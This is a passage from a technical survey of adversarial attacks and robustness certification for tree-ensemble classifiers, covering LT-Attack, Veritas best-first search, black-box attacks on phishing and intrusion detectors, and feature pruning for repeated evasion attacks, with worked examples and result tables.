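Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, designed an attack for any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions and gives each region one class. Tree ensembles do this, as do nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign an input the class of the closest training examples. The exact version finds the point closest to the original input in each region of the other class, then returns the closest of these points. In the four-tree ensemble, five rectangles have the other class, and the nearest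 is 4 away.

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, finding the point in a region closest to the input means solving a small convex optimisation problem. In a tree ensemble, each region is the box defined by a valid tuple of leaves, so its closest point is easy to find, but a large ensemble has too many boxes to search them all.

The approximate version therefore searches only a fixed number of regions, those containing the training examples closest to the input that belong to other classes. This requires the trees and the training data, which a developer testing a model has but an outside attacker usually lacks.

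The attack misses the nearest adversarial region when that region contains no training example. If the only positive training examples near (5,5) were (2,14) and (5,15), the attack would search two rectangles above x2 = 12 and return a distance of 7. With many features and trees, most regions are empty. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured an average L-infinity distance of 0.983 for the attack, nearly the full range from black to white, while the exact average was 0.014.

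### The leaf tuple attack

The leaf tuple attack (LT-Attack) of Zhang and colleagues uses the structure of the trees but needs no training data. Kantchelian and colleagues had already used this structure in their greedy search with symbolic prediction, which starts at the original input and changes one more feature at each step. LT-Attack instead starts with an input that already has the wrong class and moves it closer to the original.

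The attack stores the current position as a leaf tuple, not as a point. The distance of a tuple is the distance from the original input to the nearest point of its box. Two tuples are neighbours if they differ in the leaf of exactly one tree. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Find the point in the current box that is nearest to the original input, and list the trees whose leaf boxes have a border at that point.
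2. For each of these trees, list the other leaves whose boxes overlap the intersection of the K − 1 remaining leaf boxes.
3. Discard every resulting tuple that the ensemble puts in the correct class.
4. Move to the remaining tuple with the smallest distance, or stop if none is closer than the current one.

By the lemma on boxes, the overlap test in the second step guarantees that some input reaches all K leaves, so the attack never has to repair an impossible tuple. The attack computes the new score by subtracting the old leaf's value from the old score and adding the new leaf's value, so the time this takes doesn't depend on the number of trees.

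On the four-tree ensemble, suppose that the attack starts from (8,13). This input lies in the rectangle where x1 is above 6 and x2 is above 12, with a score of +2. The nearest point to (5,5) is the corner (6,12), at an L-infinity distance of 7. (As before, the inputs in the rectangle approach this corner but do not include it.) T1 and T4 have a border at x1 = 6, and T3 has one at x2 = 12. The leaf of T2 begins at x1 = 4, so the attack ignores T2. It considers these changes:

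| Change | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| T3 to its leaf between 9 and 12 | +1 | 4 |
| T3 to its leaf between 6 and 9 | −1 | 1 |
| T3 to its leaf up to 6 | −3 | 1 |
| Cross x1 = 6, which changes T1 and T4 | +1 | 7 |

The attack takes the first change because it is the only one that keeps the score above 0 and shortens the distance. The nearest corner is now (6,9), at a distance of 4. The lower leaves of T3 still give −1 and −3. Crossing x1 = 6 changes T1 from +2 to −2 and T4 from −2 to +1, so the score falls from +1 to 0 and the class becomes negative again. No change helps, so the search stops at a distance of 4.

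Even when an attack finds an adversarial input at the minimum distance r*, it cannot prove that no closer one exists. The certificates and the exact solver provide that proof.

### Why the trees at the border are enough

Checking every leaf of every tree would be slow, so the attack relies on a theorem that any neighbour closer to the original input differs from the current tuple in a tree with a border at the current nearest point.

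To see why, call the current nearest point x′ and suppose that some neighbour is closer. The neighbour's nearest point must then be closer to the original than x′ in at least one feature. In that feature, x′ cannot have the original value, so it must lie at an end of the current box. The box is an intersection of K leaf boxes, so this end is a border of some tree's leaf. The neighbour's nearest point lies beyond the border and therefore in a different leaf of that tree. Neighbours differ in only one tree, so they must differ in this one.

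The theorem guarantees that the list contains every useful tree, but the list may also contain trees that are not useful. In L-infinity, for example, T1 and T4 have a border at (6,12), but crossing it cannot shorten the distance because x2 determines that distance.

These lists were short in the experiments. In the HIGGS model, an average of 13.5 of the 300 trees had a border at the current point, and they produced 24 neighbours. The MNIST comparison involves 400 trees, 200 for each of the two classes, and the averages were 125 trees and 368 neighbours. The MNIST search took about 159 iterations. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one iteration takes about as much computation as running the model once, while the label-only attacks need hundreds of runs.

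The lists stay short because the intersection of the other K − 1 boxes is usually tiny. A tree of depth l with k thresholds inside that intersection contributes at most 2^min(k, l) − 1 neighbours. For T3 in the trace, k is 3 and l is 2, so the limit is 3, the number of alternatives in the table.

### What the stopping point guarantees

The search stops at a tuple when none of its neighbours is both adversarial and closer to the original input. Zhang and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result about all the leaves that occur in the closer neighbours, whether or not those neighbours are adversarial. No valid combination of these leaves is both adversarial and closer to the original input than the final tuple, even if it differs from that tuple in many trees.

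The proof uses the fact that the score is a sum. Suppose that a better combination exists. Among the trees whose leaf it changes, choose the one whose change is best for the attacker, and make only that change. The result is one of the closer neighbours. If the change does not hurt the attack, this neighbour is adversarial. If it does hurt, all the other changes hurt at least as much, so the single change costs less than all of them together. The full combination is adversarial, so the neighbour must be adversarial too. Either way the search would not have stopped. (The published proof takes the best change over all K trees. It has to leave out the unchanged ones, or the "change" it selects may be no change at all.)

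The guarantee does not cover leaves that bring no improvement by themselves. Suppose the attack starts at (5,13), in the rectangle between x1 = 4 and x1 = 6. Only T3 has a border at the nearest point, (5,12), and each lower leaf of T3 makes the score 0 or less, so the search stops immediately at a distance of 7. To reach a distance of 4, it would first have to move x1 past 6, which does not reduce the distance. Label-only attacks get stuck in the same way.

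For the models where they had exact solutions, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the final tuples were from the optimal ones. On HIGGS, the median result differed from the optimum in 23 of 300 trees, down from 62 at the start of the search. Changing all 23 leaves in one step would reach the optimum, but changing smaller groups over several steps may also reach it. Using a greedy method, they estimated the necessary group size at 8 for the median input. On the two smallest models, breast-cancer and diabetes, the median result was optimal.

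### Restarts and shared thresholds

The main protection against poor stopping points is to start from several places. The attack adds Gaussian noise to the original input until the class changes, moves the result towards the original by binary search, and then runs the leaf search. It does this 20 times and returns the closest example. In the small ensemble, only starts within about 8 degrees of straight up or so lead to the trap at distance 7, so 20 random starts would almost certainly avoid it. (The trace from (8,13) left out the binary search, which would have reached a distance of 4 by itself.)

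When a run stops, the attack tries random changes to the point it has found. In each trial, each feature moves to a nearby value with probability 0.1. If one of 300 trials gives a closer adversarial example, the leaf search continues from there.

The definition of a neighbour has to change when trees share a threshold. Pixels have only 256 brightness levels, so many trees in an image model split at the same value, and no input can cross that value in one tree alone. In the four-tree ensemble, T1 and T4 share the threshold at x1 = 6. If only one leaf could change at a time, the attack could never cross this threshold, because the left leaf of T1 and the right leaf of T4 do not overlap. The implementation therefore lets several trees change leaves together when they share the threshold being crossed.

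Ties are common in L-infinity and L1 distance, and the attack breaks them by L2 distance. To save time, it sorts the features by how far they have moved and ends an iteration early if the feature that has moved furthest already yields an improvement.

### How close the attacks came to r*

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on the XGBoost models from the certificate experiments of Chen and colleagues, with up to 500 inputs for each standard model. These are the averages in L-infinity on the standard MNIST model:

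| Method | What it needs | Distance | Multiple of r* | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP (exact) | trees | 0.014 | 1 | 375 s |
| LT-Attack | trees | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.237 s |
| Cube | scores | 0.056 | 4.0 | 4.42 s |
| HopSkipJump | classes | 0.117 | 8.4 | 28.7 s |
| SignOPT | classes | 0.195 | 13.9 | 3.70 s |
| Region-based, approximate | trees and training data | 0.983 | 70 | 4.11 s |

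(HopSkipJump's running time fluctuated, and the paper's introduction gives 1.8 seconds for the same test.)

LT-Attack was about 1,600 times faster than the exact solver and found adversarial examples half as far away as Cube's. Among the standard models, its hardest cases were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the ratio of its average distance to r* was 2.15. The ratio was at most 1.25 on six of the other seven datasets. One of the six was webspam, where the label-only attack in the earlier comparison had overestimated r* by a factor of about 35.

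On HIGGS, the attack took 0.036 seconds per input and the exact solver took 52 minutes, about 87,000 times as long. The average perturbation sizes from both methods round to 0.004, which gives the paper's ratio of 1.00, but with only one significant digit, the attack's average could be almost 30% higher than the exact one. As in the certificate experiments, the exact averages for HIGGS, covtype and both ten-class image datasets cover only 50 inputs.

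For models trained to resist attacks, the L-infinity results were closer to the optimum. The ratio on MNIST fell to 1.07, and the largest on any dataset was 1.43. Cube also did well on the robust MNIST model, with a ratio of 1.10.

The differences were much larger in L1. On standard MNIST, LT-Attack's average distance was 1.65 times the optimum, Cube's was about 10 times and SignOPT's was about 110 times. Cube's figure comes from its L-infinity examples, because it does not support the other norms. A random starting direction changes all 784 pixels, and an attack has to restore almost all of them to reach a small L1 distance. LT-Attack restores a pixel completely once no leaf in its tuple requires the change.

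LT-Attack came closer to the exact results on random forests. In L2, it matched the exact average to the printed precision on six of nine datasets. Its worst ratio to the exact average was 1.07 in L2 and 1.17 in L-infinity. The exact solver was also much faster on forests, taking 21 seconds per input for both MNIST and HIGGS in L-infinity, so an exact answer may be practical to compute for a forest when it is not for a boosted model with the same number of trees.

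Slow code does not explain the speed difference between the attacks, because calls to XGBoost's C++ library took up 57% to 73% of the black-box attacks' running time on Fashion-MNIST. SignOPT and HopSkipJump used one starting point each, while Cube and LT-Attack used 20. When Zhang and colleagues gave all four attacks the same number of starting points, from 1 to 40, LT-Attack still found good adversarial examples from only a few, and in less time than the others.

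### The choice of neighbourhood

Comparing LT-Attack with two simpler definitions of a neighbour shows where its performance comes from. For each leaf of every tree, NaiveLeaf moves the current point into the leaf's box and runs the whole model to find which other leaves have changed. In the MNIST comparison, with 400 trees of depth 8, this can take about 100,000 model runs per iteration. NaiveFeature moves the point across the nearest border in one feature at a time, which gives at most two neighbours per feature.

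Zhang and colleagues compared the three on standard boosted models in L2, without the random changes that help the search escape:

| Dataset | NaiveLeaf | LT-Attack | NaiveFeature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.081 in 2.37 s | 0.108 in 0.105 s | 0.229 in 0.069 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.080 in 3.93 s | 0.096 in 0.224 s | 0.181 in 0.061 s |
| HIGGS | 0.008 in 3.17 s | 0.009 in 0.031 s | 0.011 in 0.023 s |

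NaiveFeature is fast but gets stuck early, because reaching a new leaf often requires crossing several borders at once. This can happen even along a single feature. In the small ensemble, suppose T3's leaf between 9 and 12 had the value −3 and its leaf between 6 and 9 had the value +3. From (8,13), a search that crosses one border at a time cannot get below x2 = 12, because the next rectangle has the original class. LT-Attack checks all of T3's leaves and moves directly to the one between 6 and 9, at a distance of 1.

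NaiveLeaf finds closer examples but takes 17 to 102 times as long, and closer examples can also be found without its extra coverage. With its random changes turned on, LT-Attack reached an average distance of 0.072 on MNIST in 0.243 seconds, which is better than NaiveLeaf's result and took a tenth of the time. The exact average was 0.043, so the error was still considerable.

### Black-box attacks on security classifiers in 2026

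Researchers still use general black-box attacks on tree models. In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev applied three of them to random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets, which covered phishing pages, network intrusions (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). Andriushchenko and Hein developed one of the three attacks, Square Attack, with two colleagues, and it is closely related to Cube.

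The table gives accuracy averaged over changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
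| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Square Attack was the strongest in every row. XGBoost's average over five random seeds was 0.53 to 0.58 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack on every dataset. The choice of attack can also change which model looks more robust. On UNSW-NB15, it is the forest under HopSkipJump and XGBoost under Square Attack.

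ZOO's estimated gradients worked better on the forests. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging, which they think makes the boundary smoother. But a forest's score is a step function too, and their forests were also deeper, with up to 12 levels against 6 on the first two datasets. More splits mean smaller steps, so the change ZOO makes to an input to estimate a gradient is more likely to cross one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

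The attacks had unequal budgets. On the phishing data, ZOO could query the model 980 times per input and distance, compared with 150 for Square Attack, so a shortage of queries does not explain ZOO's failure. HopSkipJump had only eight iterations with 20 samples each and might have been stronger with a larger budget. The study ran neither an exact solver nor an attack designed for trees, such as LT-Attack or the later Veritas, so the true accuracy under the worst allowed change could be lower than even Square Attack's figures.

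For real attackers, the results may instead understate robustness. The attacks changed every feature independently, and some of the altered records could not come from any real network connection. A model may therefore score badly even if it resists every change an attacker could make in practice.

Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained the models with examples from Square Attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its average under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. The forest's average under Square Attack fell by 0.049 on the same data. XGBoost became harder for Square Attack to fool, but without a certificate it is unclear how many closer adversarial examples a better search would find.

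### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that one search with one budget found nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls such searches auditing, to distinguish them from verification.

Random search can miss adversarial examples even with two features. Within an L-infinity distance of 4.1 from (5,5), adversarial examples fill 0.9% of the allowed square, and 100 uniformly random points miss all of them about 40% of the time. Failure after many random trials is evidence that the adversarial part of the region is small, but an attacker needs to find only one point in it.

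A model can have high accuracy under attack because it is robust or because the search was weak, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. ZOO failed against the XGBoost phishing detector because its search was weak. Black-box search also mostly failed against Zaro's intrusion detectors, but in that case the exact solver confirmed that almost no evasions existed.

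## Best-first search for bounds and examples together, 2020 to 2024

Veritas, the tool from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, uses one search of the K-partite graph to find both certificates and adversarial examples, whereas merging usually gives only a certificate and LT-Attack gives only an example. As it runs, Veritas maintains an upper and a lower bound on v*, the highest score of any K-clique at distance ε. If the upper bound falls to 0 or below, ε is a certificate. If the lower bound rises above 0, the search has found an adversarial example within ε, so r* is at most ε.

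### Extending the most promising partial clique

In the search by Devos and colleagues, a state is a partial clique with one leaf from each of the first m trees. The search begins with an empty state and keeps a list of open states. Each step removes the open state with the highest priority and replaces it with its extensions, one for each of the next tree's leaves that overlap the state's box. By the lemma on boxes, every extension is also a clique, and a state with K leaves is a valid tuple.

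Unlike the folding algorithm of Chen and colleagues, which builds every partial clique, Veritas may never extend a state with a low priority. The priority of a state s has two parts:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, h(s) adds the highest value of any leaf that overlaps the state's box.

In the four-tree ensemble at ε = 2, the empty state has priority 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. Choosing the left leaf of T1 (x1 ≤ 6) sets g to −2. The other trees can still contribute at most 2, 1 and 1, so the priority is 2. Choosing the right leaf (x1 > 6) sets g to +2 but rules out the best leaves of T2 and T4. The other trees can then contribute at most −2, 1 and −2, so the priority is −1.

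| Expansion | New states, with their priorities | Highest priority on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | empty state: 6 | 6 |
| 1 (adds T1) | x1 ≤ 6: 2; x1 > 6: −1 | 2 |
| 2 (adds T2 to x1 ≤ 6) | x1 ≤ 4: −1; 4 < x1 ≤ 6: −2 | −1 |

After two expansions, no open state has a priority above −1, which proves the input safe at this distance. At that point the search has not selected a leaf from T3 or T4.

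At ε = 4.5, allowed inputs can also reach the T3 leaf with value +3, and the same two expansions lower the bound from 8 to 4 and then to 1. Three more expansions can turn the state with x1 > 6 into a complete tuple with score +1. Any allowed input in that tuple's box, such as (7, 9.2), is an adversarial example.

### Why the highest priority is an upper bound

If a valid tuple extends a state s, some input reaches all K of the tuple's leaves, so its leaf in each remaining tree overlaps the box of s. The calculation of h(s) includes every such leaf, so the leaf's value is at most the amount added to h(s) for that tree. Summing over the remaining trees shows that the tuple's score is at most g(s) + h(s).

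Every valid tuple also extends exactly one state on the list. This is true at the start, when the list contains only the empty state, and it remains true because each expansion replaces a state with all its compatible extensions. The best tuple therefore extends some state on the list. That state's priority is at least v*, so the highest priority on the list is also at least v*.

Adding a leaf shrinks a state's box, so fewer leaves of the other trees remain compatible and the priority cannot rise. The bound therefore never gets worse during the search. For a complete tuple, h is 0 and the priority is the tuple's own score. Once a complete tuple has the highest priority, no other tuple can score higher, so the search has found v* exactly.

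The priority of the empty state is the single-level bound from the merging method, and every later bound is at least as tight. But h compares each remaining tree only with the state, so it misses conflicts among the remaining trees. The number of expansions therefore depends on the order of the trees. If the search on the small ensemble starts with T3, which conflicts with no other tree, it needs five expansions instead of two to reach −1.

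In the worst case, Veritas builds as many cliques as merging does, on the order of n^K. Each priority is also slow to compute, because it can require an overlap check with every leaf of every remaining tree, up to about 25,000 checks in the 100-tree webspam model. But Veritas can reach a large clique after building only the smaller ones that lead to it, while merging must first list all the cliques of the previous level.

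### Finding examples before the search ends

On a large model, the search can spend a long time on small cliques with high priorities before it completes a tuple. To get examples earlier, Veritas runs a second search that multiplies h by a weight w between 0 and 1:

f(s) = g(s) + w·h(s)

A low weight discounts values that a state has not yet collected, so the search favours states with more leaves as long as h is positive. The method comes from planning research, where *ARA*, by Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, described a search that finds a rough solution quickly and then improves it as time allows. Veritas raises w each time it completes a tuple and continues with the same list of open states. A complete tuple is valid at any weight, so its score is a lower bound on v*.

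Devos and colleagues also state that if the weighted search returns a tuple with score S, then the best score v* is at most S/w. With w = 0.5, v* would be at most twice S. This guarantee holds under a condition that the paper does not mention.

When the search returns its tuple, the best tuple extends some open state s, whose weighted priority is at most S. If g(s) is not negative, then w·g(s) ≤ g(s), and

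w·v* ≤ w·g(s) + w·h(s) ≤ g(s) + w·h(s) ≤ S

Dividing by w gives the guarantee. If g(s) is negative, the second inequality fails.

For example, suppose one tree has the value −10 if x ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, and a second has +20 if x ≤ 0 and +1 otherwise. The two possible scores are 10 and 1. With w = 0.5, the first tree's left leaf has priority −10 + 10 = 0 and its right leaf has priority 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The search extends the right leaf, completes a tuple with score 1, and returns it because 1 is greater than the left leaf's priority of 0. The guarantee implies that v* is at most 2, but v* is 10.

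Shifting the leaf values fixes this. Adding 10 to both leaves of the first tree removes the negative values, and the returned tuple now scores 11. The guarantee then limits the best shifted score to 22, which gives a correct bound of 12 on the original scale. The constant that offsets the shift must stay out of g during the search. A footnote in the 2024 paper on multi-class models describes a similar shift for another proof, but it moves the constant into the model's base score. Because g includes the base score there, partial sums could still be negative.

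Even the repaired guarantee is weak near the decision boundary. In the four-tree ensemble at ε = 2, the shifts add up to 7, so the best score of −1 becomes 6. With w = 0.5, the upper bound is 12, or 5 on the original scale, which is too high to certify robustness. Certifying it would require a weight of at least 6/7.

The flaw has little effect on the certificates if they come from the unweighted search, which Devos and colleagues prefer for upper bounds in the version of the paper published in 2021. They report that the unweighted bounds usually converge faster and more smoothly, and they use the weighted search mainly to find examples.

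In 2024, Devos and colleagues described a different relaxation. The search considers all open states whose priority is within a fixed tolerance of the highest, using a second rule to choose which to expand, such as the one with the most leaves. The score of a tuple found this way is below v* by at most the tolerance, since the highest priority is never below v*. This guarantee also holds for negative scores.

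### Veritas against merging on MNIST

The 2020 preprint compares the two methods on a boosted MNIST model with trees of depth 5. Devos and colleagues chose a random digit and a wrong class 1,260 times, and each time ran a ten-step binary search for the distance at which the wrong class could outscore the correct one. Each of the 12,600 bound calculations had a limit of ten seconds and 4 GB of memory. The merging method combined the trees in pairs, its finest setting.

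Veritas found a tighter bound on the score every time, but this improved the certified distance in only 15.5% of the searches. The binary search uses only the sign of the bound, and in the other cases both methods led to the same distance.

Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of the searches. Pixel values are whole numbers, so finding an example at one distance and proving that none exists at a slightly smaller one can leave only one possible value for the minimum distance. However, the searches compared only two classes at a time, so a third class might have the highest total at the input found. In that case, the proven distance is a lower bound on the distance to an input that the model puts in the chosen class.

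Devos and colleagues compared speed by measuring how long Veritas took to match the best bound that merging reached. Veritas was faster in 98% of the calculations and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. These figures don't include the time Veritas spent improving the bound further.

### The changed experiments of 2021

The published version replaces the 1,260 searches with a comparison on seven datasets that includes the exact MILP. Devos and colleagues trained XGBoost models with the tree counts and depths used by Chen and colleagues, but tuned the learning rates again. The table gives the average certificate as a share of the exact average distance, and the average time per input:

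| Dataset | Merging, share of r* | Veritas, share of r* | Merging | Veritas | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 56.9% | 99.2% | 2.88 s | 0.505 s | 37.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 90.8% | 0.253 s | 6.47 s | 85.2 s |
| HIGGS | 46.3% | 88.1% | 2.87 s | 1.45 s | 2,640 s |
| ijcnn1 | 90.0% | 99.5% | 2.82 s | 0.33 s | 9.31 s |
| MNIST | 83.5% | 85.5% | 4.26 s | 2.21 s | 30.2 s |
| webspam | 68.5% | 94.7% | 1.17 s | 1.34 s | 36.2 s |
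| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.0707 s | 1.6 s | 0.66 s |

Veritas had the better average certificate on every dataset, with the largest gains on HIGGS and covtype. The claim about speed is weaker than in the preprint. Veritas was faster than merging on four datasets and slower on three, including Fashion-MNIST, where it took about 26 times as long. It was up to 1,828 times faster than the exact MILP method, but slower on the model for the digits 2 and 6, which has 1,000 trees. Devos and colleagues could not explain why the MILP solver was so fast on that model.

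Merging was sometimes quicker at first because its first level eliminates many leaf combinations without computing priorities. The time and memory used by its later levels are hard to control. On ten covtype inputs, two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds, with no setting in between. With four levels, merging ran out of its 8 GiB of memory after eight and a half minutes and returned nothing. Veritas can stop after any expansion, and it never used more than 150 MiB.

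A MILP solver can also be stopped early, since it produces upper and lower bounds as it runs, but its bounds stayed far apart until shortly before it found the optimum. Stopping it once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved 12 minutes of the 114 hours it ran over all the experiments. Veritas ran for 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact distance.

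### Searches with few or no limits on the input

Robustness checks consider only inputs within a small ball, and these inputs cannot reach most leaves. In the preprint, Devos and colleagues also ran a harder test with no ball, which was to find the highest score the model can give to any input. They used four datasets and models with 50 to 400 trees of various depths, allowing two minutes for each model. Veritas produced tighter bounds than merging in every case.

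The problems of intermediate difficulty limited random features to random intervals, leaving 10% to nearly all of the leaves reachable. Each dataset had 2,160 such problems, on models of 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8. Within the 30-second limit, Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging did. Its upper bound was better in all cases, and its lower bound was better in more than 99%.

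When neither bound was exact, Devos and colleagues measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds as a fraction of the upper bound. Veritas had a gap of at most 50% in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets, and in 69% of cases on Higgs. Merging had a gap that small in only 3% to 11% of cases. This comparison favours Veritas, because merging was not built to produce lower bounds. Devos and colleagues gave it one by adding up the smallest leaf value in each group, which is a poor estimate of the highest score, so the comparison of upper bounds is more informative.

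### Rules that link features

Veritas builds tuples one leaf at a time, so it can check each additional rule along the way and drop any state whose box contains no input that satisfies it. This never loses an allowed tuple, because extending a state only shrinks its box. The priorities also remain valid upper bounds. However, deciding whether a box contains an allowed input can be a hard problem.

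In one example from the published paper, Devos and colleagues examined a model that predicts how likely a soccer shot is to become a goal. They used Veritas to find 200 shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted probability. One cluster lay at the edge of the area, straight in front of the goal, as expected. Others lay near the corner flags. The data contained 11 shots from within a five-metre square around the corner spot, and 8 of them were goals. The people who labelled the matches probably recorded a kick from the corner as a pass or a cross unless it led to a goal or a save. The model had learned this labelling habit, and the high-scoring shots that Veritas found revealed it.

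The multiclass version of Veritas accepts only box constraints, not such rules, according to *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024), which uses Veritas to check tree ensembles that choose actions. Veritas can also extend two tuples in turn to answer questions about pairs of inputs. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) computes anytime bounds on a different quantity, the share of the input space that violates a property.

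### Searching all classes at once

For attacks that target one particular class, where the pairwise method can fail, Devos and colleagues search for a single input at which the target class has a higher total than every other class. They maximise the margin, which is the target's total minus the highest total of any other class. The attack is possible only if some allowed input has a margin above 0.

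The priority of a state is an upper bound on the target's lead over its strongest rival in any extension of that state. To compute it, the search adds the highest value still available in each remaining tree to the target's total so far, which gives an upper bound on the target's final score. It adds the lowest available values to each rival's total, which gives a lower bound on that rival's final score. The priority is the target's upper bound minus the largest of the rivals' lower bounds.

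Their forest of three trees, in which the pairwise method wrongly suggests that class 0 is possible, has these leaf values:

| Tree | Leaf | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age < 40 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | age ≥ 40 | 5 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | height < 200 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | height ≥ 200, age < 50 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 2 | height ≥ 200, age ≥ 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | body mass index < 28 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
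| 3 | body mass index ≥ 28, height < 200 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | body mass index ≥ 28, height ≥ 200 | 1 | 17 | 2 |

The direct search settles the question in two expansions:

| State | Class 0, at most | Class 1, at least | Class 2, at least | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 18 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| age < 40 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| age ≥ 40 | 18 | 19 | 13 | −1 |
| age < 40, height < 200 | 15 | 6 | 18 | −3 |
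| age < 40, height ≥ 200 | 16 | 20 | 8 | −4 |

The first expansion splits the empty state by age, and the second takes the state with age below 40 and splits it by height. The highest remaining priority is −1, so some other class scores higher than class 0 everywhere.

In the experiments, this search also showed which of the inconclusive pairwise results were real attacks. About 9% of the cases were inconclusive for boosted trees on MNIST, and nearly all of these attacks were possible. For random forests that classify dry beans, 20% were inconclusive, and four fifths of those attacks were impossible. An inconclusive result therefore gives little indication of whether an attack is possible.

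A variant minimises the margin of the correct class instead. If the minimum over the ball is above 0, the ensemble predicts the correct class everywhere in the ball, so one search can replace separate comparisons with each wrong class.

### Attacking the same model thousands of times

Measuring robustness on a test set or collecting adversarial examples for training can require thousands of attacks on one model, and Veritas and the MILP run each attack from scratch. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial examples for the same model tend to change the same small set of features. The MILP was used to generate 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two models, one trained on MNIST and one on webspam. For each model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

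Their method therefore lets only a small set of features change. Wherever a node splits on any other feature, the method prunes the branch that the original input would not take. The pruned model depends on the input, but it is smaller, so both attacks have less to search.

If x1 must stay at 5 in the four-tree ensemble, T1, T2 and T4 reduce to the constants −2, −2 and +1, and only T3 can still reach more than one leaf. At ε = 7.5, an attack on this pruned model can return (5, 12.4), where T3 contributes +4 and the score is +1. The example is also valid for the full model, because it leaves x1 unchanged and so never enters a pruned branch.

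If an attack finds no adversarial example for the pruned model, the full model may still have one. At ε = 4.5, the pruned model's highest score is −3 + 3 = 0, so the search correctly reports that it has no adversarial example. But the full model has one at (4, 9.2), which requires changing x1. Cascioli and colleagues call this a false negative.

Their second version, the mixed search, repeats the attack on the full model whenever the pruned search finds nothing or runs out of time. It finds an adversarial example whenever the full search would, and its negative answers are as conclusive as the full search's.

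### Choosing the features

A small set of features makes pruning more effective but causes more false negatives. To choose the set, the method first attacks 100 inputs with the full search and counts how often each feature changes. It then tries the 5% of features that changed most often on 100 new inputs and measures how often the pruned search misses an example that the full search finds. It accepts the set if a statistical test shows with 90% confidence that the pruned search misses examples for less than 25% of inputs. Otherwise, it tries 10%, 20% and 30% in turn, and if these also fail, it uses 40% without another test.

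In their February 2024 preprint, Cascioli and colleagues report an average false negative rate of 6.4% and a maximum of 11.8% for XGBoost models and random forests. The final version, from later that year, has new tuning and adds GROOT forests, which are random forests trained to resist adversarial changes. In that version, the average rate is 7.5% and the maximum is 17.1%, with 17% of the features selected on average.

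These rates include only wrong "none exists" answers, not searches that ran out of time. With both included, the pruned search missed about 10% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. The worst case was Veritas on a random forest for the vehicle dataset, where the pruned search missed about a third.

### How much time pruning saves

The final experiments cover ten datasets with 33 to 784 features. Cascioli and colleagues attacked 10,000 inputs for each model and limited each full search to one minute. They limited each pruned search to one second with the MILP and a tenth of a second with Veritas. The pruned search was 1.4 to 36.2 times as fast as the full search, and 9 times as fast on average. The mixed search was 1.1 to 20.5 times as fast as the full search, and 4 times as fast on average.

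| Attack and model | Dataset | Full search | Speedup, pruned | Speedup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP, XGBoost | MNIST | 23.9 min | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Veritas, XGBoost | MNIST | 47.9 s | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Veritas, random forest | road safety | 40.6 min | 33.5 | 3.1 |
| Veritas, random forest | vehicle | 42.8 min | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Veritas, GROOT forest | Fashion-MNIST | 32.2 min | 36.2 | 20.5 |

On the road safety forest, the mixed search had to repeat only 11.6% of the attacks, but these repeats took most of its time. They averaged about 0.6 seconds each, while a full search averaged 0.24 seconds across all inputs. The inputs on which pruning fails are therefore harder than average, which limits how much time the mixed search saves even when failures are rare.

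Pruning gave no consistent speedup on datasets with fewer than 25 features. The speedup also depended on the time limit. For Veritas on a Fashion-MNIST forest, the mixed search was 3.2 times as fast as the full search with a limit of 0.01 seconds, but only 1.1 times as fast with a limit of one second, because the longer limit let the pruned search spend too long on a few difficult inputs.

Forests were generally slower to attack than XGBoost models in these experiments. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also found boosted trees faster to verify, but cautions that the models differed in depth and number of trees. The models Cascioli and colleagues tested also differed in depth, with forests at 10 and boosted trees at most 6. Zhang and colleagues, using an exact solver, had found boosted trees slower than forests. A model's size may therefore matter more than its type.

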